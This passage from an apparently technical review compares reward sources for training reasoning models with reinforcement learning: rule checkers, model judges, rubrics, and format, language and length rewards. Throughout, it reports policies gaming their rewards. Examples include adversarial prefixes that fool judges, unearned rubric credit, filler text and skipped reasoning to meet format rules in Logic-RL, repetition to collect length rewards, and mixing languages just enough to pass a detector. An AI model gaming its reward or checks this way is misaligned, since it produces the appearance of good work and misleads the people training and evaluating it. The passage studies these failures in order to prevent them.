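They then trained a policy with the larger, 3-billion-parameter xVerify model. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 was still rising when training ended, at 21.7%. So a learned judge can remain reliable through at least one full training run of this size, and the premise that long training exposes a judge's errors does not hold for every judge and every run.

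### Answers that rules cannot parse

All of these datasets had fairly short answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta and two universities looked at harder cases, such as matrices, inequalities and piecewise functions. They describe a rule-based checker that failed to match −4*ni* with −4*in* because the symbols came in a different order and one answer set the *i* in a different typeface. The checker also rejected a correct infinite product that used *m* as its index where the reference used *n*.

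To compare this checker, Math-Verify, with OpenAI's o3 model, the researchers collected answers on which the two disagreed and asked human annotators which was right. The annotators agreed with each other in 168 cases and sided with o3 in 94% of them. The sample left out every answer on which Math-Verify and o3 agreed, so 94% is not Math-Verify's overall error rate.

Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers, but the annotators rejected 88 of those 93. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but that precision may not carry over to complicated expressions.

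Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets with three checkers. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, and the model scored 13.31 before this training.

| Checker used as the reward | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complex mathematical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier, a small model fine-tuned to check answers | 29.93 | 9.54 |
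| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general-purpose model | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of checker hardly mattered for numerical answers, which supports the designers who used only rules for competition mathematics. For complex answers, the choice determined whether training worked. Training with the fine-tuned judge made the policy worse, although the judge had agreed with people on 83% of the disputed answers. The researchers conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage.

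Another possible explanation is that the policy gamed the judge. Huang and colleagues had tested the same small judge and found that more than a fifth of their adversarial prefixes fooled it. In the Meta experiment, the policy trained with this judge fell from 12.5% to 0.42% on AIME 2024. A drop that large looks more like the result of a policy that has stopped solving problems than of a somewhat noisy reward. The researchers don't separate the two possibilities.

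GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in this comparison because it had also produced the reference answers, by majority vote among eight attempts. It may have been unusually good at recognising answers written in its own style. This can't explain the whole gain, because the policy also improved on AIME and on multiple-choice science questions.

A designer could also avoid the parsing problem by choosing questions with simpler answers. The researchers generated numerical and multiple-choice questions on the same topics and trained on each type separately. Training on questions with complex answers led to an average score of 31.80, compared with 31.19 for numerical questions and about 25 for multiple-choice questions. Numerical questions are easy to grade with rules and scored almost as well overall, though the gap was wider (27.34 against 29.66) on the benchmark that requires complex answers. For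 mathematics, then, the case for a model judge is fairly small unless the designer wants the model to produce complicated expressions.

### Open questions and rubrics

Rewriting the question doesn't help with medical advice or a legal memo, which have no single correct answer to compare with. A common approach is to give a model judge a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular request, each with a weight. The judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

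$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. Some versions also subtract points for undesirable features. Rubrics are meant to reduce judging errors by replacing one vague question about overall quality with many small, specific ones. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which rubric rewards outperformed rewards from overall ratings, with relative gains of up to 31% on medical conversations and 7% on difficult science questions.

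In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable rubrics are in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, rechecked the responses against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

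Every 25 iterations, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

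The starting level of 39% is not evidence of gaming, because a judge that scores a criterion inconsistently will sometimes credit it by mistake, and each such change counts as a new credit. Even the rise could have happened without gaming, since the share of mistaken credits goes up when real improvements become rarer. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off, so the policy was also receiving more and more unearned credit.

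On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy itself got worse after step 200 when trained with the weak judge, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, its score was still improving at the end of training.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the judge marked a criterion with several parts as met when the response covered only some of them. For instance, a judge might accept a response that gives only the usual dose when the criterion requires both the usual and the maximum dose. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied. In the rest, it accepted something related to what the criterion required, or merely on the same topic.

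The training reward did not show that the policy had passed its peak. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and they then measure how probable the same responses are without it. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria, removing the rubric should make less difference. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them, so a designer could use it to decide when to stop training.

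### When the rubric is the problem

A better judge doesn't make up for a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when comparing them without a rubric.

Their ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. Responses became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to accuracy and to things it should avoid. Listing facts that a good answer would mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

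A rubric can therefore reward length without mentioning it, much as a preference model can. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational, since they didn't train with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. The rubric-free ratings also came from language models, but if those models had a length bias like GPT-5's, they should have favoured the longer responses, and they favoured the shorter ones.

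*ImpossibleRubrics* studies model-written rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. In one example, the sources contain no trials on preventing an infection and give no probability that a treatment would prevent it. An honest answer would say so, but the generated rubric gave a higher score to an answer that drew an unsupported conclusion. Training a policy with this rubric would teach it to overstate the evidence, even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

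### How good a judge needs to be

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that paying for the best judge available is often unnecessary. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, with up to 12 different judges applying the rubrics. Three frontier models then scored the results.

On one set of medical tasks, the policy scored 0.46 when trained with Grok 4.20 as its judge and 0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a much cheaper model that anyone can download. Averaged over all the tasks, training with Gemma came within one percentage point of the best judge in each comparison. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the frontier models used for the final scoring. Most of the saving came from Gemma's lower price per token. Opus was too expensive to use as a training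 judge, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have worked in that role.

A judge's agreement with the frontier models only roughly predicted whether it would work. On the harder medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had agreement scores of about 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B left the policy, which had started as a copy of Qwen3 8B, worse than before. Plesner and colleagues suggest that GRPO depends on the judge correctly ranking responses to the same prompt, which agreement on separate criteria may not measure.

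This makes a cheap judge look better than it did in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, but the studies are compatible. Both found that a very weak judge can do harm, and the "strong" judge in the earlier comparison, GPT-OSS-120B, is also an open model. Both also measured success by having frontier models apply the rubrics. Plesner and colleagues therefore couldn't detect a policy that satisfied the rubric while its answers got worse in other ways. That was the failure that remained when the judge was good.

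### Training the judge on checkable verdicts

Some recent systems train the judge itself with rewards only for correctness and format. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several frontier models apply each rubric to sample responses, and treats the median credit for each criterion as the correct verdict. It then trains a smaller judge with one reward for producing output in the required structure and another for matching those verdicts or extracting the right values. It doesn't score the judge's reasoning, just as DeepSeek didn't score R1-Zero's. The trained judge then supplies rewards for the policy.

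Aggarwal and colleagues follow a similar plan for mathematics, physics and general instructions. They train a reasoning judge with verifiable rewards, then have it compare several of the policy's responses at once. They report better results than with either rules or conventional reward models, even on problems that rules can grade. The gains depended on the judge being considerably stronger than the policy and training on that policy's responses. A judge trained this way did better than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was only prompted.

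The second condition addresses a cause of reward model failure. A judge is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from them. Training the judge on fresh examples from the policy narrows that gap, but the policy will change again. Retraining the judge repeatedly would bring back the demand for resources and the complexity that DeepSeek gave as a reason for avoiding learned reward models.

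These are research systems with small policies, so they don't establish what the leading companies use for their largest models, but they show how far published methods have moved since DeepSeek-R1. For open questions, researchers now tend to have a language model judge answers against specific criteria, whereas DeepSeek used a single helpfulness score. They still prefer a verdict they can check whenever possible, even if they can check only the judge.

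The table shows the trade-off. Its error rates come from different tests, so they are more useful for identifying the kind of risk than for ranking the methods exactly.

| Source of reward | Coverage | False negatives | False positives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Short answers with a reference; programs with tests | 14% of correct mathematics answers on average; 53% in general science with one checker | Under 1% of accepted answers on standard mathematics datasets | No model needed |
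| Hybrid of rules and a model judge | Answers with a reference, in more varied notation | About 3 percentage points lower than with rules | Under 2% of accepted answers in a fixed test; far more if the policy games the judge | About 26% more training time with a small judge |
| Discriminative judge | Answers with a reference | 22–38% of the correct answers that rules missed | 1.1% or less of six kinds of fake answer | A short verdict from a small model |
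| Generative judge | Almost any task, given a reference or a rubric | 14–51% of the correct answers that rules missed | From 0% to 78% of fake answers, depending on the judge and the trick | $0.08 to $133.20 per 1,000 medical tasks |
| Preference model | Any task where a judge can compare two replies | No fixed standard of correctness; may undervalue short replies | May overvalue long or polished replies | Tens of thousands of comparisons, then one score per reply |

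## Rewards for output format and language

Format is a surface feature, so a designer who refuses to reward length or style needs a reason to reward format. The usual reason is that a rule-based program can grade an answer only if it can find it. A response to a word problem may contain dozens of numbers, and the program has to identify which one to compare with the reference answer.

The need to measure accuracy is a weaker defence of the format reward than it seems. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the accuracy check depends on the model putting its final answer in a box, which has no separate reward. The format reward is given for tags meant for human readers, which the need for measurement does less to justify.

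Even when grading depends on the format, a separate format reward may add little. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains models to reason in rounds, and a program must parse each round's output to build the next prompt. If the format breaks, the process stops without an answer and the response scores close to zero anyway. The designers therefore considered a format reward largely redundant, and they worried that it would encourage superficial template matching instead of better reasoning.

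The best argument for a separate format reward is that it can speed up learning. Suppose a base model uses the right format in 5% of its responses and solves the problem in 10%, independently of each other. Only 0.5% of responses do both, so if the reward requires both, a group of 16 has about an 8% chance of containing a rewarded response. A separate format reward raises that chance to about 56%, but most of those groups would train the policy only on format.

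### Better answers or better-placed answers

If the checker accepts answers only in the required place, training can raise the score by teaching the model to put its answers there, even if the answers themselves don't improve. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how often this happens. Lyu gave multiple-choice questions from subjects other than mathematics to four pairs of models. Each pair had a base model with about 7 billion parameters and a version of it trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards. Lyu then scored the same outputs with answer extractors from public code and with a new extractor that also reads answers stated in ordinary text.

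Training appeared to raise accuracy by an average of 22.5 percentage points with the public extractors, but only 4.0 points with the new one. Overall, 82% of the apparent gain came from answers moving to where the public extractors could detect them. On one question, both models answered correctly, but the base model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" while the trained model put B in a box. An extractor that checked only boxes marked only the trained model correct.

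Three of the four trained models came from a project that rewarded only correct answers, so a policy can evidently learn a format, such as using the box, without a reward for it. Leaving out the format reward therefore doesn't stop format from affecting the results. The 82% figure can't be used to correct published scores, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers hadn't used them for. On a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

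Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A-RSI*, found a similar effect when they audited their own training. On a random sample of 1,000 questions about images, a version of MiMo appeared to have gained 13.9 points. When they rescored the same outputs with a checker that also accepted answers not written in a box, the gain was only 1.3 points. For a Qwen model, rescoring changed the gain only slightly, from 5.1 points to 4.7.

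### Training on format alone

A more direct test is to reward only format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The model's score on a set of 500 competition problems rose by about 29 points, and its average over several benchmarks rose by about 11. Rewarding correct answers still worked better. In runs that trained on a single problem, the model rewarded for correct answers scored 7.4 points higher on the 500 problems than the model rewarded for format, although both trained models boxed their answers about equally often.

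The 29-point gain from training a model to box its answers may not mean that it learned much mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that a larger model in the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did worse when its input was wrapped in a chat template. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to its score without the template, which suggests that training recovered an ability the model already had.

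A small open experiment from 2026 had the opposite result. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in a single run on 100 school mathematics problems and rewarded only putting the answer in tags. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the loss in accuracy came within the first 20 steps, after which accuracy was 0.060 and compliance was 0.968.

This experiment measured accuracy by the last number in the response, with or without tags, so better formatting couldn't raise the score by itself. That may explain much of the contrast with the Qwen mathematics model, which could score higher just by boxing its answers. One run of a very small model is weak evidence of how large the damage would be elsewhere, but it shows that a policy can satisfy a format rule perfectly while losing most of its ability to solve the problems.

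Adding an accuracy reward to the format reward seems to prevent this. In another single run of the same model, accuracy had a weight of 0.7 and format 0.3. Format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325, although the author had expected the easier reward to crowd out the harder one.

### The format rules in Logic-RL

A model can still exploit the two rewards when they are combined. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide the best record of this in *Logic-RL*, for which they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles. In these puzzles, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out which is which. A program generates each puzzle with exactly one solution, so the answer is easy to check.

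The prompt asks for reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. A response gets +1 if its format is correct and −1 if it isn't. The answer gets +2 if it is fully right, −1.5 if it is wrong, and −2 if it is missing or can't be parsed.

A correct, well-formatted response therefore scores 3, and a wrong one in the right format scores −0.5. If the tags are right but the answer is unreadable, the total is −1. The program checks the answer only after the format has passed, so a response with broken format presumably counts as having no answer and scores −3, even if it solved the puzzle. A policy that can't solve a puzzle can gain 2.5 points by getting the format right, and solving the puzzle adds another 3.5.

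Under the early rules, the policy earned the format reward in several ways the designers had not intended. It skipped the reasoning and answered directly, put the reasoning inside the answer tags, or guessed repeatedly. Sometimes it filled the reasoning section by repeating the question or writing phrases such as "thinking process here", similar to the placeholder text in the prompt.

Xie and colleagues also list correct answers written in a form that the program couldn't extract. These responses lose reward, so they are false negatives of a rule-based checker, unlike the filler text, which is reward hacking in the ordinary sense.

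The team tightened the rules as they observed the outputs. Each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, and the answer had to be extractable. They also recommend ending the prompt with the opening reasoning tag, so that the model starts inside the reasoning section. They also added a requirement that the reasoning be genuine, which is much harder to enforce because the regular expressions (text patterns) they used can reject known filler phrases but can't distinguish a valid deduction from a plausible imitation.

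Logic-RL describes its final reward as "nearly unhackable", and the results give that claim some support. Average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight characters, more than any in training, it rose from 1% to 67%. Randomly guessing the roles of all eight characters would be right about once in 256 attempts, so the model must have learned to solve the puzzles. Its score on AIME problems also more than doubled, although training included no mathematics.

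The reward resists hacking mainly because of the answer check, under which guessing earns little reward. The format rules appear secure because people had already found and blocked the tricks this policy tried. Another model, or a longer run, might try different ones. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the reward is no longer hacked in the ways people noticed.

### When a strict format rule does harm

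Strict format rules can also penalize good work. Xie and colleagues considered starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it tended to write Python code, which broke their format. They tried removing the system prompt and penalizing certain kinds of markup, but this didn't fully solve the problem, and they chose a different model.

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how penalizing format errors affects training. Their usual reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For comparison, they trained with a reward that also gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not putting the final answer in a box.

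Llama-3.1-8B was weak at following instructions. Under the strict rule, its responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but it also got worse later in training, and its reasoning became much shorter. With the plain reward, average accuracy on the project's mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen.

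Zeng and colleagues explain that the penalty punishes correct attempts by a model that hasn't yet learned the format. For example, in a group of four responses, one for each combination of right or wrong and boxed or unboxed, the strict rule gives the wrong boxed response 0 and the right unboxed one −1. GRPO's rescaling turns these scores into advantages of +0.30 and −0.90, so training would make the wrong response more likely and the right unboxed one less likely.

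This explains Llama's trouble better than Qwen's. If nearly every response is already in a box, the penalty rarely applies, and it isn't obvious why it would do harm late in training. In *Logic-RL*, where the penalty was at least as strict, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B made almost the same progress as the instruction-tuned version. The two projects used different algorithms, problems and prompts, any of which could matter. The comparison also tested a harsh penalty, so it provides little evidence about a small bonus for good format.

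*PrAg-PO* (2026) likewise reports that adding a simple format bonus to the accuracy reward often works best, and that elaborate rules can reduce accuracy. One of its example rules rewarded a boxed answer only if fewer than 70 characters followed it. This was meant to stop the model from trailing off into gibberish, but it could make training collapse early.

A format reward may make no difference, as in a brief test in *RM-R1*. The usual reward there was +1 for choosing the better of two responses and −1 otherwise, and the program read the choice from answer tags. The models had already learned the format from long worked examples, which is nearly the opposite of Llama's situation. Models that already follow the format need a format reward least and are also least at risk from a strict one.

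### Three ways to combine format and accuracy

A designer can add a format reward to the accuracy reward, give the accuracy reward only when the format is correct, or not reward format at all. The table shows the rewards for the same four responses under each choice, with each reward worth 1. The numbers in brackets are the advantages when the four responses form a group.

| Response | Format added | Format required | No format reward |
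|---|---|---|---|
| Right, formatted | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1) |
| Right, unformatted | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1) |
| Wrong, formatted | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1) |
| Wrong, unformatted | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1) |

Adding the accuracy and format rewards with equal weight gives a right answer without tags the same reward as a wrong answer with them. Requiring the format treats the untagged right answer as a failure. Leaving out the format reward gives that answer full credit, but only if the checker can find it without tags. If the checker looks only inside tags, as *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s did, leaving out the format reward has the same effect as requiring the format.

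Some designers keep the sum but limit the format bonus. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives 0.375 for closing the reasoning section properly and another 0.375 for writing something after it. The maximum bonus of 0.75 is below the accuracy reward of 1, which the designers say prevents reward hacking. This limit does ensure that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. In the group above, though, the right answer without the format would get an advantage of only +0.2, so training would hardly reinforce it.

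The limit doesn't help when every answer is wrong. Suppose all sixteen responses in a group are wrong and only one has the required format. Under the additive design, that response gets an advantage of +3.87 even if the bonus is small, as much as the only correct solution to a very hard problem would get. If very short responses are the easiest way to get the format right, training will favour them. In the other two designs, all sixteen responses score 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

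Liu and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how often a policy learns only from format and stopping. Their reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for format, and deducts 0.3 if a response doesn't end properly with a boxed answer. They proved that the format and stopping terms can never give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. But in one stage of training, only 166 of the 196 problems that produced nonzero advantages had both right and wrong answers. On the other 30, about 15%, the policy was learning only from format and stopping. Two stages later this fell to 8 of 163, so the effect may be mostly temporary.

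Another way to keep the format reward under control is to change how rewards are rescaled. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) points out that adding rewards before rescaling them loses information. If one of two responses scores 0, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one of the two rewards or both. GDPO instead rescales each reward separately and then adds the results. In five runs on a tool-calling task with a small model, this method scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format.

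They also tried removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Correctness improved just as much, but the policy didn't reliably learn the format. Removing the division to weaken a format reward may therefore make the reward too weak to teach the format.

Separate rescaling still doesn't solve the problem of the sixteen wrong answers. Their accuracy scores are all equal and contribute nothing, while their format scores still differ and get rescaled to full strength. A better remedy is to reward the easier quality only when the response has achieved the harder one. *What Broke & Why* recommends this for format, and the NVIDIA team recommends it for any pair of rewards that differ greatly in difficulty, though their own test paired accuracy with length.

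With that rule, a correct answer scores 2 if it follows the format and 1 if it doesn't, while every wrong answer scores 0. A correct answer therefore always scores higher than a well-formatted wrong one. However, a model that rarely solves problems gets little help learning the format. For such a model, a few worked examples or a simpler prompt is probably a safer way to teach the format than a larger reward.

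### Paying for reasoning in one language

Output format is arguably part of measuring correctness, but the language of the reasoning is not, because a checker can read a boxed 12 whether the working above it is in English or Chinese. Although DeepSeek at first rewarded only correct answers and output format, it added a reward for language when it trained DeepSeek-R1.

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found such switching in many reasoning models and plausibly attributes it to training rewards, which usually depend on the final answer. The answer therefore tends to stay in the user's language, while the reasoning can use whatever language helps. Switching also increased with task difficulty.

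DeepSeek's reward is the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

DeepSeek added the language reward directly to the rest of the reward, for both reasoning problems and other tasks. A response entirely in the target language gets 1, and one that is one-fifth in other languages gets 0.8. Since the score is a fraction, two responses can easily differ by a small amount, and GRPO will magnify that difference in a group of equally wrong answers.

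To measure how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a distilled model with 7 billion parameters with and without it. The reasoning drifted further from the target language as training went on without the reward, but stayed consistent with it. The model trained with the reward did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted this loss because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward "aligns with human preferences, making it more readable".

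DeepSeek rewarded reasoning in one language to get a quality other than accuracy, and knowingly accepted a small loss of accuracy in return. This is consistent with the objection to rewarding confounds, which is strongest when a designer wants only correct answers and uses some other quality as a proxy for them. But DeepSeek measured the loss on only one fairly small model, mostly in languages that its base model knew well.

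The loss of accuracy can be much larger in other languages. *Think Natively* (2025) trained models to reason in the language of the question. Rewarding accuracy alone gave the highest accuracy but a language consistency of zero, because the policy learned to answer in English. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found a similar trade-off without reinforcement learning. Instructing models to reason in the user's language reduced accuracy substantially, especially on complex tasks, and so did further training on 100 to 250 examples.

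Xie and colleagues concluded instead that mixing languages hinders reasoning, and recommended a penalty for it, because they found that responses containing certain foreign words earned lower answer scores. Difficulty could explain this correlation. If a policy mixes languages more on hard puzzles, those responses will score worse even if the mixing does no harm. The experiments that change the language directly are more convincing, and they mostly find that keeping to one language lowers accuracy.

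A policy can also game a language reward. M-Thinker, the system in *Think Natively*, used a language detector that gave one yes-or-no verdict on the whole response. It also used a stronger model to reward reasoning that matched a version in another language. When *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) tested this combination, the reasoning often contained many Chinese and English words. The policy appeared to use its stronger languages to earn the reward for matching reasoning, while including just enough of the target language to pass the detector.

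DeepSeek's fraction is harder to exploit in this way because every foreign word lowers the score. But a policy can still raise the fraction by adding words in the target language. If 80 of 100 words are in that language, the reward is 0.8. Adding 100 words of filler in the same language would raise it to 0.9, even with the 20 foreign words left untranslated.

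## Rewards for longer or more elaborate reasoning

A reward that counts tokens directly favors filler even more. Several teams have rewarded long reasoning anyway, because accuracy and length often rise together during training, as they did in DeepSeek's run with R1-Zero. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.1% to 37.1% while its responses grew steadily from about 500 tokens. If longer reasoning makes a model more accurate, rewarding it should speed up training.

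Length can rise with accuracy without causing it. A policy that learns to check its work will write more and make fewer mistakes, both because of the checking. A reward for length gives just as much credit for tokens that check nothing.

Within a single trained model, the correlation between length and correctness can even reverse. Chen and colleagues measured a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to 500 competition problems. The correct ones averaged 3,295 tokens and the incorrect ones 14,442. Hard problems take more steps and the model fails them more often, a failing attempt tends to go on longer, and some responses repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Rewarding brevity because of these figures alone would be no better justified than rewarding length because of the opposite correlation.

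Accuracy can also rise without longer responses. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a rule-based answer check, and its average score on four benchmarks rose from 21.2% to 41.0%. Its responses to competition problems never became longer than they were at the start of training. To find out what rewarding length does, researchers have to change only the reward.

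### The cosine reward

Yeo and colleagues wanted to stabilise length as much as increase it. They started with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to write long solutions from a stronger model's examples. When they rewarded only correct answers, its responses outgrew the 16,000-token window and accuracy eventually fell to near zero. They then made the reward depend on length:

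$$R = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response and $L_{\max}$ is the limit. The reward moves smoothly from $r_0$ for a very short response to $r_L$ for one that almost fills the space. Right and wrong answers have different end values, which in one set of runs gave these rewards:

| Answer | Very short | Half the limit | Just under the limit |
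|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A response that reaches the limit gets −10. The idea was that the model would solve easy problems briefly and think longer about problems it was getting wrong.

The reward depends on the response's length, though, whether or not the added text is reasoning. Suppose the policy has a 50% chance of solving a problem, however much it writes. A very short response then gets an average reward of −4, and one just under the limit gets +0.5. With these values, longer responses get a higher average reward whenever the chance of success is below 10/11 (about 91%), even if the extra tokens are useless.

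At first the cosine reward made length and training accuracy more stable, and the model did better on benchmarks than with the plain reward. With more training, however, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard problems by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The upward pressure on length was greatest when training accuracy was low, which is consistent with the reward values, since a wrong answer can gain up to 10 points from length and a right one loses at most 1.

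The researchers penalized repetition by giving a reward of −0.05 to each token in any run of 40 tokens that had already appeared in the response. With the penalty, responses became shorter and benchmark scores improved. The penalty worked better when it mainly affected tokens near the repetition than when it counted equally against all earlier tokens (58.0% versus 55.7% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems). A model could still avoid the penalty by rewording a step each time it repeated it.

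The success of the cosine reward doesn't clearly show that rewarding length helps, because the cosine reward gives long correct answers less than short ones and heavily penalises responses that reach the length limit. Much of its advantage over the plain reward may come from keeping responses within the context window. In another run, Yeo and colleagues gave no reward for a very short correct answer and up to 10 points for a long one. Responses became much longer, and benchmark performance suffered because the model often failed to finish within the limit.

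### Paying in proportion to length

Chen and colleagues tested a simpler reward:

$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + R_{\text{correctness}}$$

The correctness term is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the limit is 10,000 tokens and two responses solve the same problem. One takes 2,000 tokens and scores 1.2. The other gives the same solution, then goes over it again until it reaches 8,000 tokens, and scores 1.8. If the group also contains a wrong response of each length, GRPO gives the long right answer an advantage of +1.25 and the short one +0.67.

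Every right answer still scores higher than every wrong one. But if a response that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong, it scores 1 − 1 = 0, more than any wrong answer that stops earlier. On problems the policy can't solve, it therefore gets the most reward by generating text until it reaches the limit.

The team also tried less direct ways to encourage length, such as training only on problems where the right responses were longer than the wrong ones. Another reward added up to one point for words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", with the maximum at 20 uses. All these methods made responses longer, and the reward proportional to length lengthened them most. As responses grew, fewer of them finished within the limit and accuracy fell, except with the keyword reward.

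Chen and colleagues conclude that length is "a consequence, not a cause" of better performance. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a policy rewarded for length will produce extra length that doesn't help, as the premise about confounds predicts. Because accuracy fell mainly when responses reached the length limit, the experiment doesn't show that extra reasoning is useless when there is room for it.

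Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, reproduced the proportional reward and quickly got the same failure. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were reaching the 3,072-token limit. This low limit probably made the problem appear sooner.

### Training toward a target length

The same paper contains the best counter-evidence. Xin and colleagues trained models on mathematics without using any reference answers. A response earned 1 point for putting a valid mathematical expression in a box, and up to 1 more for its length. With $x$ as the fraction of the limit that the response uses, the length reward was:

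$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - (1 - 2x)^2 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 1 - 2(2x - 1)^2 & \text{if } x > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

The reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the length limit, then falls to −1 at the limit. A badly formatted response can score at most 0. Right and wrong answers of equal length receive the same reward.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B nevertheless improved from 16.7% to 40.0% on AIME 2024, while a run that rewarded correct answers on the same problems reached only 26.7%. On a larger training set, the format-and-length reward led to higher scores than the correctness reward on all three main benchmarks, averaging 56.8% against 53.0%. It also averaged 18.8% against 16.3% on three tests that the model was unlikely to have seen before.

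The length term seems to have contributed to this. With a reward for format alone, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.6%. Adding the length term also raised a Llama model's score from 30.4% to 35.7% and a Mistral model's from 27.7% to 31.8%, though rewarding correct answers still worked best for both. The length term made almost no difference for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The 40.0% score is a lead of only four problems over the correctness reward, with 12 right answers against 8 on 30 problems attempted once each. In the same pair of runs, the two rewards tied on MATH-500, and the correctness reward did better on the third benchmark.

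A second version of the length reward used straight lines instead of curves, with the same peak and end values. It averaged 51.0%, slightly below format alone. The two versions differ by almost six points despite being so similar, so either the shape matters or differences of that size can arise by chance. Xin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the exact shape doesn't matter.

They also checked for repetition by measuring the longest repeated passage as a share of each response. This share fell sharply in the first 15 steps and then stayed low. However, their appendix includes a response in which the model repeatedly writes that it will solve the problem again, then repeats the same equations. They acknowledge that such responses may exploit the length reward. An average over 500 problems could easily hide this behaviour if it occurs mostly on the hardest ones.

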